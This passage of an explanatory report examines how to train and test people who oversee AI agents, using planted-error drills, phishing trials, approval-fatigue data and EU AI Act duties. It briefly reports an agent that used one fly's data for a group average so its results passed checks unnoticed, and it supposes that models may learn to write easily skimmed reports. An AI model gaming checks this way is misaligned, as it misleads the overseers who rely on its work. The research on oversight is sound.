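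How much this matters depends on the stakes. The overseer who finished the imaginary course B catches 80% of wrong refunds and pauses 10% of sound ones. If two refunds in 1,000 are wrong, she pauses about 100 sound ones to catch 1.6 wrong ones on average. At the earlier prices, this costs about $1,580, compared with $300 if she never paused. For the $200,000 storage volume, where a check costs $50, she should pause unless the evidence favours a sound action by more than eight to one, so a trainee who pauses too often does little harm there.

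### When the thing to find is rare

Psychologists have studied rarity mostly through visual search, in which people look for a target in a picture, such as a T among Ls or a knife in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, about half of the pictures contained a target in one condition and few did in the other, most often 2% to 5%.

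When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) was 1.8 standard deviations higher on average, a very large shift. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, didn't change detectably. In some experiments, rarity alone has raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30% or 40%. Radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ detectably from novices.

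The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The researchers also obtained usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

Raising the criterion is a sensible response to rare errors, but it becomes dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. People who oversee AI also seem to start from a high criterion. In Yan's experiment and in the tests of Magentic-UI, people leaned towards letting items through even though more than a third were wrong. They would presumably lean further if only one item in 500 were wrong.

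Feedback can make the shift worse. People who were told after every picture whether they had been right shifted about one standard deviation more than people who got no feedback, although the true difference could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9. When targets are rare, people are told after nearly every picture that there was nothing to find. Immediate feedback therefore suits a short session full of failures, but in a long, realistic one it could teach trainees to stop looking. A summary at the end of each block had no detectable effect on the shift, but all the evidence on summaries comes from one publication.

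Without feedback, people sometimes drift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari in which people sorted items one at a time and widened a category to include milder cases as examples of it became rarer. An overseer who rarely sees a wrong refund might similarly begin to stop refunds that are merely untidy. Studies of visual search haven't reliably found this drift. Overseeing an agent involves both searching a log and classifying an action, so it isn't clear which way an overseer without feedback would drift.

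### Bursts of failures

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was interrupting the ordinary search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. Afterwards, people found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

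*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting single targets would work as well as a burst of pictures in which targets are common. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 pictures, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers added a burst of 50 pictures with feedback, half of them containing a T. In the other, they scattered 50 extra pictures through the session, all containing a T, and told students after each one where it was. Both versions raised detection of the real targets by similar amounts.

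False alarms didn't rise this time, which the researchers take as a sign that students got better at finding targets. But students raised false alarms on only about 1% of pictures to begin with, so a small change in how readily they reported targets would have been hard to see.

Later experiments found that the benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. Students searched for two targets, a T and an O. When researchers planted only one of them, students became better at finding that one but not the other. In an experiment with 81 students, 80% of the planted targets were of one kind. Detection of that kind rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the change for the other, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could easily be chance. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planted targets drew people's eyes towards things that looked like them.

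An employer who plants only duplicate taxi receipts may therefore train overseers to find those and little else. Letters are a severe test of whether practice with one target helps people find others, because a T and an O have almost nothing in common. Becker and colleagues think that planting guns, knives and bombs might improve the search for weapons in general, but nobody has yet shown this for bags, or shown a similar effect for overseeing agents. The planted targets also made up between a sixth and a quarter of all the pictures, far more than a workplace would tolerate.

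Airport baggage screening is a long-running example of planting artificial threats in real work. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was artificial. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Catchpole in which detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that didn't, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because airports that adopt the system may differ in other ways.

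*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having two people screen. For an agent that can delete a company's data, adding a second approver may be simpler than inserting known failures.

### Reliance drills

In September 2024, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, proposed planting errors in the output of AI systems that people use at work. They count someone as over-reliant if she tries to follow AI advice on a problem that she would solve better alone, and a reliance drill deliberately worsens the advice to see whether she does. Their main example is a doctor who uses an AI assistant to draft emails to patients. A drill has five steps:

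1. **Decide how to impair the AI.** The mistake has to matter without being obvious. Here it is a small medical inaccuracy that could harm a patient. An investigator can edit the draft by hand or instruct the model to mislead. With such an instruction, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini confidently gave the wrong diagnosis for a heart sound that it usually identified correctly.
2. **Assess the risk.** An unannounced drill in normal work is the most realistic, and one in a training environment is the safest. The email system can block sending during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills when something is urgent. Hunter and colleagues would never run one in live nuclear command.
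3. **Run the drill.** About one draft in 1,000 contains a planted mistake. If the doctor tries to send it, the system flags her as possibly over-reliant.
4. **Check for collateral harm.** The investigators make sure that no bad advice got through, and look for anxiety, low morale and excessive distrust of the AI. They debrief the doctor.
5. **Correct over-reliance.** The doctor hears about her mistake immediately. Repeated failures lead to a course. If many doctors fail, the organisation changes how they work with the AI, or removes it.

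If one draft in 1,000 were a drill, a doctor who sends 20 of these emails a day would see one about every ten weeks and would need four years to see 20, which is far too slow to judge her individually. A hospital with 200 such doctors would collect 20 results a week, enough to notice if doctors in general were checking less.

Planting errors at the same rate would probably do little to keep anyone alert. If one draft in 500 already contains a real error, the drills raise the total from two per 1,000 drafts to three. Becker and colleagues had to plant far more errors to change how people searched. A manager therefore has to choose between planting errors rarely, which measures an organisation's performance with little effort, and planting them often, which might help individuals but uses up their time and patience.

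Hunter and colleagues also designed a test of their idea, but they report no results. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour, either alone, with AI help, or with AI help and one or two drills followed by feedback. Comparing the two groups with AI help would show whether the drills reduced over-reliance and whether they led students to reject good advice.

### Planting an error in an agent's run

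In 2026, Mitchell and colleagues proposed testing overseers of agents with planted errors, which they call "canaries", a term from software engineering. They suggest that missing one should trigger a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. One advantage is that the check doesn't depend on overseers noticing their own fatigue.

Planting failures is harder with agents than with emails. A wrong sentence in a draft does nothing until the doctor sends it, but an agent builds each step on the one before. If the overseer approves a planted command to delete a volume, the software has to discard the command and tell her so. It also has to keep the exchange out of the text the agent works from. If the agent reads her message saying "you chose the wrong volume", it may apologise for something it never did and abandon a sound plan. A conscientious overseer might also escalate at once and get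 the agent suspended across the company, so the software should announce the drill as soon as she responds, whatever she decides.

If most of the alarming requests an overseer sees turn out to be planted as drills, she may treat the next one as another test. Showing her that some planted requests would have done damage doesn't solve this. The safest rule is probably that she must respond to every request as if it were real.

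Employers can tell staff that drills happen without telling them when. The hospital in the phishing trial described below did this, and assured staff that their results would not affect their employment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers can reuse the data for performance reviews. Hunter and colleagues add that people who dislike being tested may switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor, which would leave the employer worse off.

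Mitchell and colleagues also raise Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. An overseer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors can refuse anything slightly odd, so managers should also plant sound requests that look suspicious, like the justified deletion in the PocketOS twin, and score overseers on both. Overseers may also learn to recognise planted errors by their style or timing, so the set needs to be replaced regularly.

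### What happened with phishing

Companies have run a similar exercise for years by sending staff fake scam emails. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the trick and how to spot the next one. Hunter and colleagues treat this practice as a model for reliance drills, and unlike the drills, it has been tested in large trials.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. In 2023, 19,789 employees received a simulated phishing email each month for eight months. The hospital divided them at random into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw training, which was either general or tailored to that email, and was either a page to read or a series of questions. The control group saw only an error message.

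On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. With so many people, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny compared with the differences between the emails. The table gives the click rates for four of the ten emails.

| Subject of the simulated email | Control group | Range across the trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
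| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training did nothing visible against the most tempting email, which is the one an attacker would choose.

In the Berlin experiments, by contrast, two missed alarms in training made students far less likely to overlook the next one. Several differences could explain the gap. The Berlin students sat through their training, whereas over half of the hospital's sessions ended within ten seconds and employees completed only 24%. The hospital trained only people who clicked, typically about one in ten each month. Its emails also changed from month to month, and lessons about one kind of failure seem to carry over poorly to another. Overseers may pay more attention, because checking the agent is their job, while spotting scams distracts nurses from theirs. No trial has tested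 whether overseers do.

An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), was even more discouraging. It followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training after a failed simulation didn't make people more resilient and could make them more susceptible. Some of the same researchers later ran a smaller study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). According to Ho and colleagues' summary, training in that study brought a small improvement, but people who got only an email warning of the consequences of another failure did just as well. If the benefit came from the reminder, a planted error might also work mainly by reminding people that errors exist, which employers could do for less money.

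One result in the hospital trial seems to favour practice over reading. Among people offered the questions, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who hadn't. Those who completed the reading page showed no such benefit, and people who completed several of these pages did worse. But people chose whether to finish, and those who answer every question may be more careful to begin with. Completing several pages also required failing several times. Ho and colleagues think the difference between the formats points to a real effect of the questions, but concede that selection could explain it.

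The trial also shows that passing one test is weak evidence that someone will pass the next. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, and hundreds who had avoided seven simulated emails fell for the eighth. Similarly, an overseer who catches one planted error may still miss the next.

Lain and colleagues found that employees who reported suspicious emails let their company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, and that they kept reporting over long periods. Overseers could report problems with agents in the same way, so that the first person to notice an agent splitting hotel bills warns everyone else who uses it.

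### How quickly the benefit fades

Much of an overseer's decline may happen within hours. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session than early on, and an annual refresher can't fix that. An overseer's expectation that errors occur probably weakens more slowly, over days or weeks of uneventful work. Wolfe's bursts restored that expectation for the rest of a session, but experiments that short can't show whether it would last for days.

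Knowledge from a course lasts longer, though perhaps not by much. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people scored higher on security quizzes straight after training, but four or five months later scored no better than they had before it. In another study the gain was gone after one month. The hospital's yearly security course can't help to set an interval, because it had no visible benefit that could fade. People who had taken it in the past month clicked on simulated phishing emails about as often as people who had taken it more than a year before.

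Other professions retrain people on fixed schedules. Airline pilots typically return to the simulator about every six months, and resuscitation certificates often last two years, although the skills tend to decline within months of a course. These intervals reflect regulation and cost as well as evidence, and how quickly people forget chest compressions is a poor guide to how quickly they lose the ability to judge refunds. No study seems to have measured how long training lasts in people who oversee AI agents, and the AutoCAMS and medical simulation studies tested people too soon after training to show this.

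An overseer can also lose the ability to do the work herself, which she needs to check the agent and take over from it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, so the employee would file some of her own expense claims by hand. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a forum post on AI safety, argues that organisations assume they can return to manual work if the AI fails, but rarely practise or audit this. The post is more an argument than a study, but an employer can test its claim in an afternoon by switching the agent off.

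Employers could find a refresher interval by experiment. They would train overseers, divide them at random into three groups, and test one group after a month, another after three months and the last after six, using scenarios they had not seen. Each person should take only one test, because a test with feedback is also practice and would make the skill seem to last longer than it does. The tests should use the agents' real error rate, or at least include enough sound actions to show whether people have become more or less ready to intervene.

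A fixed interval between training sessions will still be wrong whenever the agent changes. If the developer replaces the model a week after the course, the overseer needs new examples then, even if the next session is months away.

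## What can training not fix?

An overseer can complete all her training and still approve a wrong refund because 40 requests are waiting or her manager counts how many she clears. Several researchers think working conditions limit oversight more often than a lack of skill does. If they are right, an employer who buys a simulator without changing those conditions will gain little from it.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

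In 1983 Bainbridge described the irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what it is doing, so she is least prepared to step in when it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An employee whose agent files her expenses may stop reading the policy, and after a year she may not recognise a claim that breaks it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on people's approvals, so if tired overseers approve any report that reads fluently, later models may learn to write reports that are easy to skim.

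Overseeing AI may plausibly make people worse at judging its output, but the evidence is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and present no new data. One experiment they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this evidence is early and concerns writing, not supervising. Other studies found that people misjudge AI output, but did not show that overseeing AI had made their judgement worse. Much of the remaining support comes from older automation or from developers who describe the work as stultifying. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that tracked people supervising agents for months and measured whether they caught fewer mistakes.

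Mitchell and colleagues respond to the possible objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine only evaluates results, while someone using an agent has to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't establish whether people get better at it.

Their remedies fall into six categories, and training is one of them.

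| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The overseer records her own view before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent asks for approval only where a decision needs human judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers track review times and plant errors |
| Training and exercises | Overseers do the task without AI, learn what errors to expect and learn to notice when their attention slips |
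| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shorter shifts |
| Role design | The overseer gains nothing from approving, and has no volume targets |

Mitchell and colleagues want employers to combine training with breaks, rotation and audits, which they point out still work when an overseer's judgement is failing. Training works through her judgement, so it is likely to help least when she is exhausted.

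### How strong is the evidence on approval fatigue?

Mitchell and colleagues treat approval fatigue as a known problem, but their evidence is citations and users' own accounts. The best measurement is Anthropic's test, in which testers refused about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester faced only one such command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been quicker to approve from the start.

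If testers really do refuse fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on, training alone probably can't make up for it. Suppose a course doubled the refusal rate throughout the session. A trained tester would refuse 10% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, still less than the 17% an untrained tester refuses at the start, so sending testers fewer prompts would do more good.

### What oversight took in a biology laboratory

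*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. Passi also co-wrote the other paper, with Mitchell, so the two are not independent.

In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the permitted margin. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

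In another test, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo first checked a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. But the plot can look normal even if every label is shifted by one frame. This error can happen when an agent moves data between Python and MATLAB, because Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one.

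Ryo's plot is a good example of what training can teach, because it lets him check an important assumption at a glance instead of reading a log. But he also had conditions that many overseers lack, since his team kept records of each run, examined them afterwards and had no customer waiting. Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need knowledge of the system, a view of what it does, control over it and the chance to intervene in time. They found that developers concentrate on intervention, since a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Their cases illustrate how oversight can fail, but they come from one laboratory and don't measure how often it does.

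The amount of text is a problem even for simple tasks. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Someone monitoring them live would have to keep up as they worked. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight of several interacting agents may not be feasible.

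*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper from 2026, calls the live monitoring loop "structurally compromised" and argues that oversight should happen through specifying the task beforehand and inspecting the work afterwards. That would reduce the time pressure, but both take skill, and the rules people wrote in Yan's experiment let a lot of overreach through. A course could therefore spend less time on live monitoring and more on writing instructions and reading finished runs.

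### Why vigilance costs more as errors become rarer

An employer can usually see whether an approved claim turned out to be wrong, but not how carefully the overseer checked it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have modelled an employer who therefore pays for correct results. In their model, summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an overseer who checks nothing earns almost as much as one who checks everything when the agent is nearly always right, so the pay needed to make checking worthwhile rises as the agent improves.

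In an invented example, checking an expense claim takes effort that the overseer values at $1, and it corrects 80% of wrong claims. She receives a reward R for every claim that turns out right. If a share p of claims is wrong, checking raises her chance of the reward by 0.8 × p, so it is worth her effort only if 0.8 × p × R is more than $1.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Reward needed per correct claim |
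|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 |
| 1% | $125 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 |

If a wrong claim costs the company $150 and 1% of claims are wrong, checking saves $1.20 per claim. That is worth $1 of effort, but the company would have to pay $125 per claim to get the checking done. If 0.1% of claims are wrong, checking saves 12 cents per claim, so the company shouldn't want every claim checked anyway. The difficulty is greatest when errors are rare but expensive, such as deleting a storage volume.

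Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. When pay rises linearly with accuracy, the payment needed grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More complicated schemes, such as bonuses for overall accuracy, may slow this growth, but any payment based only on accuracy must still rise without limit as p approaches zero.

These results assume that pay can't fall below zero. If the company could instead deduct $125 for each wrong claim an overseer let through, an overseer who checked would lose only about 25 cents per claim on average when 1% are wrong. Real employers can reprimand or dismiss people, so the true cost probably rises less steeply than in the model. But heavy penalties for misses could lead overseers to refuse anything doubtful.

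Training helps in this model, up to a point. If practice halves the effort a check takes, the reward needed also halves. But if the agent's error rate then falls to a tenth of what it was, the reward needed rises tenfold.

Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for catching planted errors. If 5% of claims contain a planted error, a check catches 80% of them, and each catch earns $25, then checking earns the overseer an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $25 = $1 per claim. That covers the effort however rarely the agent makes real mistakes. Their model applies to workers who must supply the correct answer. If overseers only approve or refuse, the employer would also have to penalise false alarms.

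Pay affects how people work with AI. In the experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), 180 people classified images with AI advice. Dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and improved the joint results, while static ones encouraged people to game the scheme. Some overreliance therefore comes from motivation, at least in paid experiments on images. Beliefs about the AI may matter too. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge an AI system's ability and choose their effort accordingly. A course could correct that misjudgement, but Skitka's students followed an aid's mistakes even though they underestimated its reliability.

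### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions. Researchers at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, adopted the same four, according to the seminar report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues). Sterz and colleagues think training could in principle help with all four, but it can do much more for some than for others.

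| Condition | What training can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Access to knowledge: she knows enough about the situation and her options | Much: typical failures, where to find evidence, how to read it | Evidence on the screen and time to read it |
| Power to act: something she can do would prevent the harm | Little: quick and correct use of the controls | Controls that work and permission to use them |
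| Self-control: she can keep her attention on the task and carry out her decisions | Some: noticing that her attention is slipping | Rest, and a job that isn't too dull |
| Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk | Some: understanding what the role requires | Goals that don't conflict with the role |

In their account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. An overseer who can't stop an agent is not responsible for what it does, though her employer may still blame her. Passi and Singh call people in this position "moral crumple zones". A training certificate could make things worse for her, because the company can point to it when something goes wrong.

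Permission to stop an agent does little good if an overseer is penalized for using it. For the refund outside policy, the company's pausing threshold was 0.10. Suppose each pause costs the overseer $3 of her speed bonus, and each wrong refund she approves costs her an average of $4 in later trouble. Her own threshold is then 3 / 4 = 0.75. A course could make her much better at judging how likely a refund is to be wrong, but she would still have a financial reason to approve one that is 50% likely to be wrong.

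Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. This is a hypothesis, but an employer can easily avoid the problem by requiring no more explanation for a pause than for an approval. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. They also describe a hiring process with two official overseers, in which neither might feel responsible. Faas and colleagues add that people are more likely to want to oversee well if they find the work satisfying.

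### When skill really is the limit

A lack of skill still limits oversight in some of the experiments described earlier. In the third study of Magentic-UI, participants missed nearly half of the wrong answers, even though they had no queue and no penalty for rejecting an answer. In the 2008 Berlin experiment, students with the same workload missed far fewer silent faults if they had experienced missed alarms in training. The many early approvals in Anthropic's test may also reflect a lack of skill, though the testers had little at stake.

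An employer can find out which limit applies by testing the same people twice, once in a simulation with enough time and no targets, and once at work with planted errors and ordinary conditions. If they catch 80% of the errors in the simulation and 30% at work, more training is unlikely to close the gap, and the employer should look at workload and incentives. If they catch 30% in both, they need training or clearer evidence on the screen. Errors should be equally common in both tests, because people miss more of them when they are rare. Several limits can apply at once, so giving more time to an overseer with poor judgement may only delay the wrong decision.

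### What EU law requires

Training is one of several requirements in the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, from deployers, which use them at work.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
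| 4 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI for them | 2 February 2025; amended in July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems that people can oversee effectively during use | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them | The same dates as Article 14 |

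Article 4 of the AI Act previously required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission proposed dropping the duty, but legislators kept a weaker version. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that organisations no longer have to guarantee any particular result. They should document their training but needn't certify that each person is competent. An employer could probably comply with a slide presentation that leaves overseers no better at catching errors.

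The duties for high-risk systems are stricter. Mitchell and colleagues summarise Article 14 as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs and override or reverse them. Article 26 also requires that overseers have authority, which no course can give them. Most high-risk systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. The amendment delayed the duties by 16 months for those systems and by one year for AI in regulated products.

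Many of the agents discussed here, such as those that write code or file expenses, probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so only Article 4 would apply to their overseers. An agent that screens job applicants or evaluates staff would generally be high-risk. The Act doesn't require private individuals to oversee the AI they use at home.

It is less clear what counts as effective oversight. The legal group at Dagstuhl said any threshold requires a value judgement, and asked whether the Act even permits highly autonomous AI in high-risk work. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives a standards committee time to publish technical standards, and systems that follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. Those standards could require overseers' catch and false-alarm rates on unfamiliar scenarios. A regulator would learn more from those rates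 than from an attendance record.
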